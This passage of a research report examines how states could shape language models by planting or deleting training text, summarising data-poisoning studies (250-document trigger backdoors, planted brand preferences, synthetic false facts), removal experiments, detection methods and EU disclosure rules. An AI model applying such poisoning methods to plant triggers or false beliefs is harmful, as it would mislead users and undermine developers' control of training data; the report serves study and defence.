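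Both sets of documents contain claims of success from people whose income depends on it. Parscale's team told Axios it was "seeing success" in getting AI systems to use its information, but declined to publish any data. The SDA credited a false story about Volodymyr Zelensky buying his mother two apartments in Dubai with 86 million views. By its own count, 10 million of those came from 19 "project contractors" who shared the story. Even an accurate count of views wouldn't show how many people believed the story or whether any chatbot repeated it.

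Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *Time*, reports frustration in Jerusalem that things had "only gotten worse" since Parscale's hiring. The complaint seems to be about Israel's standing with Americans, which depends far more on the wars in Gaza and Iran than on anything a chatbot cites. The websites could have changed some chatbot answers without improving Israel's popularity.

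## Experiments that add or remove training documents

Nobody has shown that the Israeli sites or the Pravda network changed what any model learned in training, and comparing existing models with their corpora can't show whether they did. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) counted between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, depending on the corpus, and found that models' political stances closely followed the balance of the text. But the corpora were politically very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so the comparison reveals little about how a different mix would have affected the models' stances.

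To isolate the effect of a set of documents, researchers have to train models that differ only in whether their training data included those documents. This is expensive, so most of the experiments use models far smaller than commercial ones, and most use gibberish, brand names or biology instead of political content.

### The 250-document result

DFRLab's figure of 250 planted documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Training on 100 of them wasn't enough to plant the behavior, but after training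 on 250, models of every size wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish.

Surprisingly, the attack worked about as well on the largest models as on the smallest, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the corpus, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. In a smaller experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and success again depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

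It doesn't follow that 250 articles could change a model's political views. Clean text presumably never used the trigger, so nothing else in the corpus taught the model what should come after it, however much clean text the corpus contained. But a corpus also contains an enormous number of documents about NATO or Xi Jinping, many of which contradict what a state publishes. The effect also appears only when someone types the trigger, whereas a state wants to reach people who ask ordinary questions.

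Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They also leave open whether the effect would survive realistic post-training. When they continued training the language-switching models on clean text, the effect slowly weakened.

### Preferences planted in pretraining

An older experiment comes closer to propaganda because it needed no trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had planted. In one of their four attacks, they planted conversations that always favoured the same side of a comparison. Fifty comparisons were between rival products, such as HP and Epson printers, and another fifty were factual, with the planted conversations favouring the wrong answer.

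The bias survived two kinds of post-training. When the researchers asked the largest model whether Texas is bigger than California, it answered that Texas is slightly smaller and made up an area for each state. The effect of a different attack, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not survive. This makes sense because safety training directly addresses harmful requests but not the size of Texas. Political subjects probably fall between these two cases, since developers train models in how to answer some political questions.

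The 0.1% share came to 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison if the researchers divided them equally. To influence a large model, a state would need far more text if success depends on the share of training data rather than the number of tokens. For a model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, like Olmo 3, a 0.1% share would be 5.9 billion tokens, or almost 12 million articles of 500 tokens each. That is not far short of everything the Pravda network has published. A million tokens would be only 2,000 such articles. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller shares only with an attack that made models produce gibberish, which still worked at 0.001%.

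Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, also varied the share of planted text in a test of preferences. They added short exchanges favouring one of two brands, for example Citroën over Renault, to the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then measured how often a model rated a sentence favouring that brand as more likely than the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models, trained without the exchanges, did so slightly more than half the time. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

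| Planted share of tokens | 65 million parameters, before post-training | After | 1.3 billion parameters, before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so these shares can be converted into token counts. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points before post-training. About 284,000 moved a 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points, although it had trained on 11 times as much other text. The number of planted tokens therefore seems to matter more than their share for preferences as well. But ordinary web pages seldom state outright which of two carmakers is better, so the planted exchanges had little direct competition.

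Post-training removed most of the effect, and a larger share of it in larger models. This is hard to reconcile with the lasting bias that Zhang and colleagues found in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different post-training data, which may explain the disagreement. Graf and colleagues also tested only three pairs of brands. How long a planted preference would last in a commercial model is still unknown.

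Planted text also has to reach the corpus. Graf and colleagues simulated posting comments on other people's web pages and estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would end up in a training corpus, mostly because few pages accept comments and the filters discard most of the pages that do. At that rate, someone would have to target about 1.5 million pages to get 2,000 planted documents into a corpus.

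### False facts from synthetic documents

Some researchers plant false facts to find out how deeply a model can believe them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had an AI write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that took a false fact for granted. They continued training Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, generally one fact at a time. The model usually began to accept a fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 1 to 5 million tokens in total.

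How firmly the model accepted a claim depended largely on plausibility. It held most firmly to claims about recent events that could easily have happened, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS. It accepted claims that contradicted basic knowledge less consistently. After training on a false law of gravity, it used the law to solve physics problems but could recognise the error when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing the law.

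The model mostly kept the more plausible beliefs when the researchers told it that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense. It also kept them through four rounds of argument with another model, which it sometimes tried to persuade. In a test on a smaller reasoning model, more time to think made almost no difference.

In experiments, it made little difference whether training documents attributed a claim to famous institutions, invented ones or none at all. Stating the claim clearly and consistently mattered more. When the number of documents was fixed at 40,000, more varied documents made the model better at applying a fact to related problems but hardly affected its answers to direct questions. A network that republishes one article many times might therefore teach a model to repeat a claim but do little to help it apply the claim to related problems.

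Models held less firmly to facts supplied in the prompt, which is also where a chatbot puts the pages it retrieves. Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandoned these facts under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to train models to accept whatever facts their prompt states. This worked better than prompting alone, but the models still abandoned the facts more easily when challenged than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. A user may therefore find it easier to argue a chatbot out of a claim it has just read on a propaganda site than out of one it learned in training.

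At least one of the planted facts was political. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes models trained on 40,000 documents falsely reporting that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban. Even this claim can be checked against the vote result, and Slocum and colleagues note that they did not test normative beliefs, such as whether a ban would be right.

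The order of training also differs from what a state would face. Slocum and colleagues trained a finished chatbot on false documents, so no later training could weaken their effect. A state's articles normally enter earlier, during pretraining.

### Removing a subject

Researchers have studied removal mainly as a way to keep dangerous knowledge out of models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without biology text that could be relevant to biological weapons. Their stricter filter used a list of keywords and removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

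The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version of a test about the missing subject, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The gap in their knowledge persisted even after the researchers trained them on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. Safeguards added in post-training failed more than ten times sooner.

Casademunt and colleagues found that honesty training on unrelated subjects recovered facts that a Qwen3 model had learned but did not state. Similar training on unrelated text had no such effect on the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data, because those models had little hidden knowledge to recover.

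The filtered models did well on questions they could not answer from memory when the prompt included a scientific abstract that contained the answer. A chatbot with a gap in its training could therefore answer through retrieval, provided that censors have not deleted every page on the subject and the chatbot's search finds one that remains.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The filtering had a greater effect on larger models. When they removed whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. Removing individual medical tokens wherever they occurred reduced its performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth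 of the computing power.

The difference shows how much a model can learn from passing mentions. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. A censor who blocks pages about a massacre but misses mentions of it in biographies and travel writing may leave enough for a model to learn the main facts. Reviewers who delete such mentions sentence by sentence, as they could on Baidu Baike, might leave a much larger gap in the model's knowledge.

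Rathi and Radford also found that models trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. This weakens the argument that Chinese developers need text about Falun Gong in their training data to pass the refusal test. The models were small and the subject was medicine, but a model can evidently learn to recognise questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data.

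### Adding and removing compared

| | Adding text | Removing text |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About 250 documents for a trigger, and roughly 2,000 to 10,000 for a false fact | Most text on the subject, including passing mentions |
| Durability | False facts withstood argument, but results on whether preferences survive post-training conflict | The gap withstood about 300 million tokens of later training |
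| Side effects | Models could bring up a planted fact in unrelated answers unless the training included ordinary text too | No measured loss on unrelated subjects, though the filters also removed harmless text |
| Reversibility | Clean training weakened a trigger | Text in the prompt filled the gap for that answer, but retraining was slow |

The amounts added and removed aren't directly comparable, because the additions concerned one fact or preference at a time and the removals covered a whole field of knowledge. Removing one minor event from a corpus would mean deleting much less text than removing medicine. A state also has much less control than O'Brien and colleagues, who could filter every document their models would see, whereas a state can delete pages on servers it controls.

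*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested both adding and removing training text about how AI systems behave, in the same set of models. Filtering out ordinary web text about AI made a model less likely to choose misaligned actions, meaning actions its developers don't intend. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, cutting the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on one set of questions.

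O'Brien and colleagues added false biology documents, hoping to make their models' ignorance last longer. By contrast with the previous result, the documents had no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores. The team suspects that rewriting the documents one by one didn't give the models a coherent false picture, and that the text taught them enough about biology to guess better.

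A distinction O'Brien and colleagues draw between knowledge and propensities may explain the different results. They hypothesize that precise knowledge comes from a small part of the corpus, so removing that part removes the knowledge. A propensity, such as a tendency to be rude or to follow certain principles, doesn't depend on any particular fact, so they expect it to be harder to filter out. If this holds for politics, censorship would work best against specific facts, such as the names of people killed at a protest, while flooding would be better suited to changing a model's general attitude towards a government. Waight and colleagues' experiment training Llama on scripted news fits the prediction about flooding.

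### Political opinions and rival text

The experiment closest to real political influence on larger models is *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026). Simulated users with different political outlooks argued with a model for five turns about propositions from a political questionnaire. Four models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position.

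The team then continued training two Qwen3 models on 52,304 articles from Wikipedia or on the matching articles from Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopaedia. With the 8-billion-parameter model, left-leaning users had an advantage of 13.1 percentage points after training on Wikipedia, but right-leaning users had an advantage of 1.2 points after training on Grokipedia. With the 32-billion-parameter model, left-leaning users had an advantage of 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 after training on Grokipedia. The choice of encyclopaedia made less difference with the larger model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

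This is good evidence that the choice of political text can change how a model responds, since the two versions of each model differed only in the text used for extra training. Slant may not be the only cause, because the encyclopaedias also differ in style and authorship. The experiment measured which users a model agreed with, not what it would say about politics unprompted. The same design would work for Russian Wikipedia and Ruwiki, whose differences Trokhymovych and colleagues have already listed.

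In a real corpus, a state's claims appear alongside text that disputes them. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) trained four small models on facts with two conflicting answers. One of them, Qwen3 4B, gave each answer a probability of about 37%, compared with 60% for an answer that had no rival. If a state and its critics publish about the same amount, a model might therefore be about as likely to repeat one account as the other.

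Waight and colleagues expect consistent wording to give a state more influence, and one experiment offers some support. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), researchers trained models on problems that appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. They then compared the right answers with all the wrong ones the models could have given. The right answers' share was 5 points above an even split, but fell to 7 points below it when the wrong answers followed a pattern the models could learn. Even then, the right answer remained more likely than the specific wrong answer in the training data. A similar effect could favour scripted news over more varied criticism of a government, but that is speculative because political criticism is not a set of random errors.

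*Layer of Truth* (2025) compares repeated misinformation in training data with the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe statements they have heard often. Unlike researchers running an experiment, a state can't decide exactly how many times a model sees a claim, because reposting across sites and deduplication change the number. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) provides 118 million state media articles that researchers could use to study this repetition, though its own tests of influence used retrieval.

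The experiments apply most directly to an obscure, plausible claim that nobody has disputed, such as the invented capture of Volnoye. Suppose a model needs at least 2,000 documents to accept the claim, and Common Crawl keeps storing less than 3% of the Pravda network's English articles. The network would have to publish more than 66,000 articles about one village, almost four days of its total output, and more to make up for the copies that developers filter out. The 2,000 figure comes from further training a finished model, so a claim that enters during pretraining could need more documents, or fewer if no other claim competes with it.

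## Detecting added text and missing text

If the Pravda network did publish 66,000 articles about Volnoye, anyone with access to the corpus could look for them. The pages would have recognisable wording, many would be copies of one another, and the corpus may also record each page's address and date. Deletion leaves no such evidence, so a corpus with no pages about a massacre looks the same whether censors removed every account, witnesses were too frightened to write one, or there was no massacre. To find a gap, researchers need outside information about what the corpus should contain.

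### Addresses, copies and dates

The quickest check for added text is to compare the web addresses in a corpus with a list of known state sites. This works well for sites already identified, such as those in Clock Tower X's filings. It misses state text that has spread to other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of the Chinese state phrasing. A carelessly compiled list also flags sites it shouldn't, as Brandizzi's probably did with *Ukrainska Pravda*.

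Developers can find the reposts by comparing wording. The five-word matching that Waight and colleagues used relied on about 730,000 articles that they already knew to be state-coordinated. Without such a collection, a developer can group documents that share long passages and examine the largest groups on political subjects. It's best to do this before deduplication, which removes the copies and most of the evidence of who published the same text and how often. This kind of comparison misses translations altogether.

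Publication dates also help. When dozens of sites publish the same text on the same day, somebody has probably coordinated them, but it may be a news agency or a company with a press release. To trace the coordination to a state, investigators have usually needed technical clues, such as the advertising code that TigerWeb's website shared with early Pravda sites. A cleaned corpus normally contains only each page's main text, so anyone looking for shared code has to go back to the raw crawl.

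### Searching a corpus for a phrase

Reading a whole corpus for every search would take far too long. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that counts how often a phrase appears in a corpus and retrieves the documents that contain it, or those that contain several phrases together. The engine uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the engine can find the first and the last by repeatedly halving the list. In a list of a trillion positions, finding each one takes about 40 halvings.

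However, the index takes up about six times as much space as the text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used a compressed index that is only 44% of the text's size. They indexed 46 terabytes of text, including three Common Crawl releases from January to March 2025, in 50 days on one machine. They estimate that indexing the full Common Crawl archive would take 1,200 machine-days. Counting how often a short phrase appears takes less than half a second. Their search page is public, so outside researchers can use it without a developer's budget.

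Xu and colleagues used the index to look for test questions that had leaked into training data. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and called the question "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared in the corpus. The same measure would show how much of a TASS article is in a crawl. Searching English pages for "BRIKS" might also turn up Pravda translations on sites that aren't on any list, along with some unrelated spelling mistakes.

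*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's answer back to the training data by looking for the longest passages in the answer that also appear there word for word. A match shows that the model could have learned the words from the matching documents, but it doesn't prove that it did, and a common phrase may appear in thousands of documents.

Changing a few words can disrupt an exact search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name split the passage into shorter pieces, which also appeared in many other files. Paraphrasing a news article would presumably cause the same problem.

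### Why a good classifier can be mostly wrong

A classifier can recognise state text without an exact match. But state text is a small part of most corpora, so even a low error rate on everything else produces many false alarms.

Suppose a classifier is right 91% of the time on both state-scripted and other documents, and 1.64% of a corpus is state-scripted. In a million documents, it would give these results:

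| | State-scripted | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 16,400 | 983,600 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 14,924 | 88,524 | 103,448 |
| Not flagged | 1,476 | 895,076 | 896,552 |

The classifier flags about 10.3% of the corpus, but only about 14% of what it flags is scripted. Deleting everything it flags would remove about six ordinary documents for each scripted one.

This illustration combines figures from two studies. The 91% is the overall accuracy of CensorshipDetector, which Ahmed and colleagues built to recognise text from censored outlets, whether or not the state had scripted it. The 1.64% is the share of Chinese documents in CulturaX that Waight and colleagues matched to state-coordinated news. At its separate accuracy rates for state media (93%) and the *New York Times* (87%), CensorshipDetector would flag about 14% of the corpus, and only about 11% of the flagged documents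 would be scripted.

In general, if a share *p* of the documents is scripted, and the classifier flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the others, the share of flagged documents that are scripted is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

For half of the flags to be correct at *p* = 1.64% and *s* = 91%, a developer would need to cut *f* from 9% to about 1.5%. It may be easier to raise *p* by checking only documents on political subjects. At the rates Waight and colleagues found for political keywords, from 3.28% to 23.98%, between 26% and 76% of the flags would be correct if the classifier erred no more often on political text than on other text. It would probably err more often, because an independent report on a party congress looks more like state news than a recipe does.

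### Testing a model whose corpus is secret

If a company keeps its corpus secret, outside researchers can't run any of these searches and have to test the model instead. A memorization test can show that a model was trained on a text, but a failed test is very weak evidence that the text was missing from the training data.

Articles may have been in a model's training data even if it recites none of them when tested. Suppose a model memorizes 1% of the articles it trains on, the estimate Waight and colleagues cite for a small model. If a researcher tests 100 articles that were all in the corpus, there is roughly a 37% chance that the model will recite none of them. The researcher would need about 300 articles to have a 95% chance of at least one success, and more if many of them were near copies.

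Membership inference is a more sensitive test. It uses how well a model predicts a text to estimate whether the text was in its training data, even when the model can't recite it. A common starting point is the model's average surprise per token:

*L*(*x*) = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. A low *L* suggests that the model was trained on the text, but it could also mean that the text is easy to predict, as official prose full of stock phrases often is.

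To allow for this, a researcher can check how well another model predicts the same text, or compare the text with similar articles published after the model's training data ended. But it is hard to find a capable Chinese-language model that has certainly not seen Chinese state news, and later articles are harder to predict anyway because they mention new people and events. The companies behind closed models also often don't provide the probabilities the method needs.

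Both tests miss text that a model was trained on but did not memorize. Training once on an article, among trillions of other tokens, may change the model's predictions of that article's text too little to measure. This matters especially for flooding, because thousands of differently worded articles could together shift a model's answers even if it memorized none of them.

### What the EU makes companies disclose

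The European Union's AI Act offers another way to learn about a secret corpus by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, while models already on the EU market by then have until August 2, 2027. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

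Under the template, developers list the largest 10% of the domains they crawled, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the largest 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Most websites are small, so a site with tens of thousands of articles, like news-pravda.com, would probably be on the list if a developer had crawled it fully and used the text. Clock Tower X's sites have hundreds of pages at most, so they might not be listed.

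Even a complete list would cover only what was collected by the developer's own crawlers or by crawlers working on its behalf. A developer that gets the same pages from Common Crawl has to name Common Crawl but not the sites in it. The summary also doesn't have to give the proportions in which the developer mixed its sources, or cover pages that a chatbot retrieves while answering. The AI Office will not check whether a developer used specific content.

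In practice, companies have disclosed even less. The domain field in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists kinds of site, including "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", but names no domains. A government resource could be an American court archive or a Russian ministry's website. The summary names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl. NVIDIA appears to have left the domain field blank in a summary for its Nemotron models.

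The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, has been collecting and grading the summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, a paper from the same project, found only five published by January 12, 2026. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, dated August 7, 2026, reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled and that most had not said which version of Common Crawl they used. If researchers knew the version, they could search that release and at least find out which state pages the developer had started with, before any filtering.

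AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list, now has 80 training-data summaries, but the group thinks another 46 models should have one but don't. In August it had found only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since joined the list. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Most of the best grades go to small, open projects, where outsiders have less need to guess what the data contains.

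The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies, after several hacking incidents involving AI models. The requests therefore concern much more than training data, but AIAL cites a Euractiv report that the Office is also investigating the summaries. If the Office insisted on the list of domains, outsiders could check for state sites that a developer had crawled, though not for articles that had spread to other sites.

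### Looking for what is absent

A search for missing text has to start with a reference list that the censor did not write. Researchers could use the censored events, human-rights reports and blocked Wikipedia pages that Pan and Xu drew on, or Ahmed and colleagues' blocklists and database of political prisoners. If the corpus is open, they can search it for each item and count the documents that mention it. Questioning a model is a poor substitute because its answers may omit facts it learned.

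For some items, counting documents isn't enough. Of the 582 blocked keywords that Ahmed and colleagues used, 130 concern subjects such as Xi Jinping, which censors restrict to prevent negative discussion. A corpus will have plenty of documents about Xi, so the researcher has to look for particular criticisms or facts. The list of facts that Casademunt and colleagues compiled could help.

A low count may also just mean that few people cared. Suppose a corpus has 2,000 English documents about a protest in China and only 40 in Chinese. For an earthquake in the same province, it has 2,000 documents in English and 1,000 in Chinese. At the earthquake's ratio, the protest would also have 1,000 Chinese documents, so the corpus has 4% of the expected number. One pair of events proves little, and foreign reporters may be unusually interested in Chinese protests, which would exaggerate the gap. A researcher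 could check for this by making the same comparison in a country with a free press.

For obscure subjects, missing text is easier to detect by counting documents across many subjects together. If a little-known prisoner would be expected to appear in two documents, there is a 14% chance of finding none even without censorship, assuming that mentions occur independently. But 500 such prisoners should appear in about 1,000 documents in total, and finding only 50 would be hard to explain by chance.

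Censorship and neglect are not the only possible causes, and each should leave a different pattern:

| Cause | What a researcher would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Censors deleted pages | Older crawls contain pages that disappeared faster than comparable pages on other subjects |
| People were afraid to write | Few pages from the start, although people writing in the same language abroad covered the subject |
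| Few people were interested | Similarly few pages about comparable subjects that censors ignore |
| Publishers blocked the crawler | Pages that are online but absent from the crawl |
| The developer filtered the text | Pages in the raw crawl but not in the finished corpus |

The first pattern is the most convincing, because the old crawl proves that the text existed. But pages also disappear for ordinary reasons, and censors often delete social media posts before any crawler reaches them. Fear is the hardest cause to establish, since people abroad may write more about a subject because they are freer to do so, or because exiles care about it more than those who stayed.

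The reference lists also have gaps, because they contain what journalists, activists and researchers managed to learn. They cover famous dissidents and large protests much better than a village dispute that police ended before anyone posted about it. If nobody outside the village heard of the dispute, a researcher would have no reason to search for it.

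## Filtering, labelling and rebalancing training data

Suppose a developer finds thousands of near-identical pages about the capture of Volnoye in a corpus, but only 40 Chinese documents about a protest, compared with 1,000 about a comparable earthquake. The developer can delete the Volnoye pages, label them with their source or give them less weight, but none of these steps adds information about the protest.

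### Excluding domains

The simplest filter is a list of web addresses whose pages the developer discards before training. Such lists are easy to assemble. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* alone supplies 1,183 state media addresses, with ratings of how much the government controls each outlet.

Excluding listed sites works well against a network that publishes on its own sites, as Pravda does. It does much less against China's scripted news, because only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. In the earlier protest example, a government added 1,800 favourable documents to a corpus with 400 critical ones, which cut the critical share from 40% to 14.3%. If 12% of the added documents are on listed sites, excluding those sites raises the critical share only to 15.5%.

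Excluding state media also sacrifices useful text in small languages. In FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, state media supply 17.8% of all Uyghur pages, and 58.5% of those come from outlets rated as controlled. A developer who removed the controlled outlets would lose about a tenth of the corpus's Uyghur text, along with whatever the model could have learned about the language from it. In Chinese, state media's own sites supply only 0.2% of pages, so excluding them would remove little text and have little effect.

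Errors or disputable judgements in the list also affect the corpus. In 2025 the rating of the US Agency for Global Media, which includes Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, changed from independent to controlled. That change affected about 9 million English pages, more than Russia's total of 8.3 million. Because the dataset applies the 2025 ratings to every year, a developer who excluded all controlled outlets would also discard what the agency's journalists wrote when it was still rated independent.

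Developers can use the same lists for retrieval. GDI's list of 191 sites cut the number of Claude's answers whose searches returned those sites from 30 of 34 to 1, but about as many answers agreed with the claim as before.

### Deduplication

Deduplication is a good defence against a network that publishes one article on dozens of sites, but how good depends on where the developer looks for copies. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online can enter the corpus again every time the crawler returns. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and 58 million after removing duplicates across the whole collection.

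Keeping copies of the same page from different crawls probably favours states over their critics. A government's article can stay online for years, while a post that censors delete within a month appears in one crawl at most. Deduplicating across crawls would remove that advantage, but it would not recover anything censors deleted before the first crawl. It would also reduce a banned article to one copy, even if activists had reposted it many times to keep it available.

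Text inserted into many different pages is harder to catch because the surrounding text differs. When Graf and colleagues simulated planted comments, adding a deduplication step did not change how many survived. They also tested a newer step, using a language model to rewrite web pages before training. This removed planted gibberish but kept about two thirds of planted claims. Rewriting would presumably also change the wording that phrase-matching depends on, so developers should search for state text first.

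Graf and colleagues suggest paying more attention to where text comes from. A developer could remove user comments, give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, or compare a page with older captures to see what someone has added. That comparison could also reveal deletions.

### Quality filters

Early filters often relied on lists of words. C4's developers built the corpus from a single crawl in April 2019 and discarded every page that contained a word on a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list removed about 30 million documents. In a sample of 100,000 of these, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, and other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list removed 42% of documents that a dialect classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned,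 compared with 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned.

Nobody involved was trying to silence these writers, but the filtering still left a gap in the training data. A similar list could easily remove testimony about sexual violence in a prison, which is also the kind of text a censor would delete.

Most developers now also use classifiers, which learn to tell exemplary text from ordinary web pages and then score every page in the crawl. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the exemplary text was Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and used it to score about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

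They also ran the filter on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Schools in wealthier, more urban and better educated areas scored higher, though each effect was modest. Where local house prices were twice as high, for example, scores were one percentage point higher. Style and subject mattered more. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than articles about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5.

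If these preferences extend to other kinds of writing, the filter would score a state news agency's long, impersonal report on a party congress above a short first-person account of a protest. Filtering would then increase the imbalance between state media and independent accounts in the training data.

Newer classifiers typically reproduce a large model's ratings of how educational pages are, but a page's style still affects its score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three classifiers gave the rewritten pages higher average scores, and between 5% and 7% of pages went from rejected to accepted. Ruwiki and the encyclopaedias that the Social Design Agency planned would already have this advantage, since they began as copies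 of Wikipedia.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that classifiers can also respond to irrelevant features such as length. It attributes their success to removing the worst pages, since the pages they keep don't closely resemble the high-quality examples. According to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), quality filters leave most toxic text in place. There is no reason to expect them to remove propaganda more effectively, since its language is usually more polite.

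The effect of filtering on a corpus's political balance is less clear. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* compared four English pretraining corpora. The two least curated had 2.55 and 2.27 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Olmo 3's main corpus had 1.77, and the more selective mix for its later training had 1.66. All four leaned the same way on each of eight policy issues, though on some issues they differed in how strongly. Curation may have reduced the imbalance without reversing it, but the corpora also differ in their sources, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the filters. The classifier that sorted the documents also missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones. A left-right scale is also a poor measure of state influence, since an editorial praising Xi Jinping could be classed as left-leaning, right-leaning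 or neutral.

Developers may eventually filter less. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The filtered versions worked better for small models or short training runs. But with enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters predicted other text better when they had been trained on the unfiltered sample. The strictest filter had kept only 2.1% of the sample, which left models far less to learn from. The researchers extrapolate that the same could become true of all of Common Crawl once a developer uses about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations for training, far more than they used themselves.

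Dropping the filters would let the eyewitness posts back in, along with every translated Pravda article. Mohri and colleagues showed that large models still perform well when their training data includes random strings and scrambled sentences. They name false content that looks just like high-quality text as a possible exception. They did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl, but it could make up most of the available text on a particular political subject.

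### Labelling the source

A developer can label state text with its source in the training data instead of deleting it. Ordinary pretraining treats a joke and an encyclopaedia article as the same kind of text.

The idea has some experimental support. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies mixed with junk, with seven tokens of junk for each token of useful text. The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special marker in front of every useful passage, the reduction was only a factor of 2, although they gave the model no explanation of the marker.

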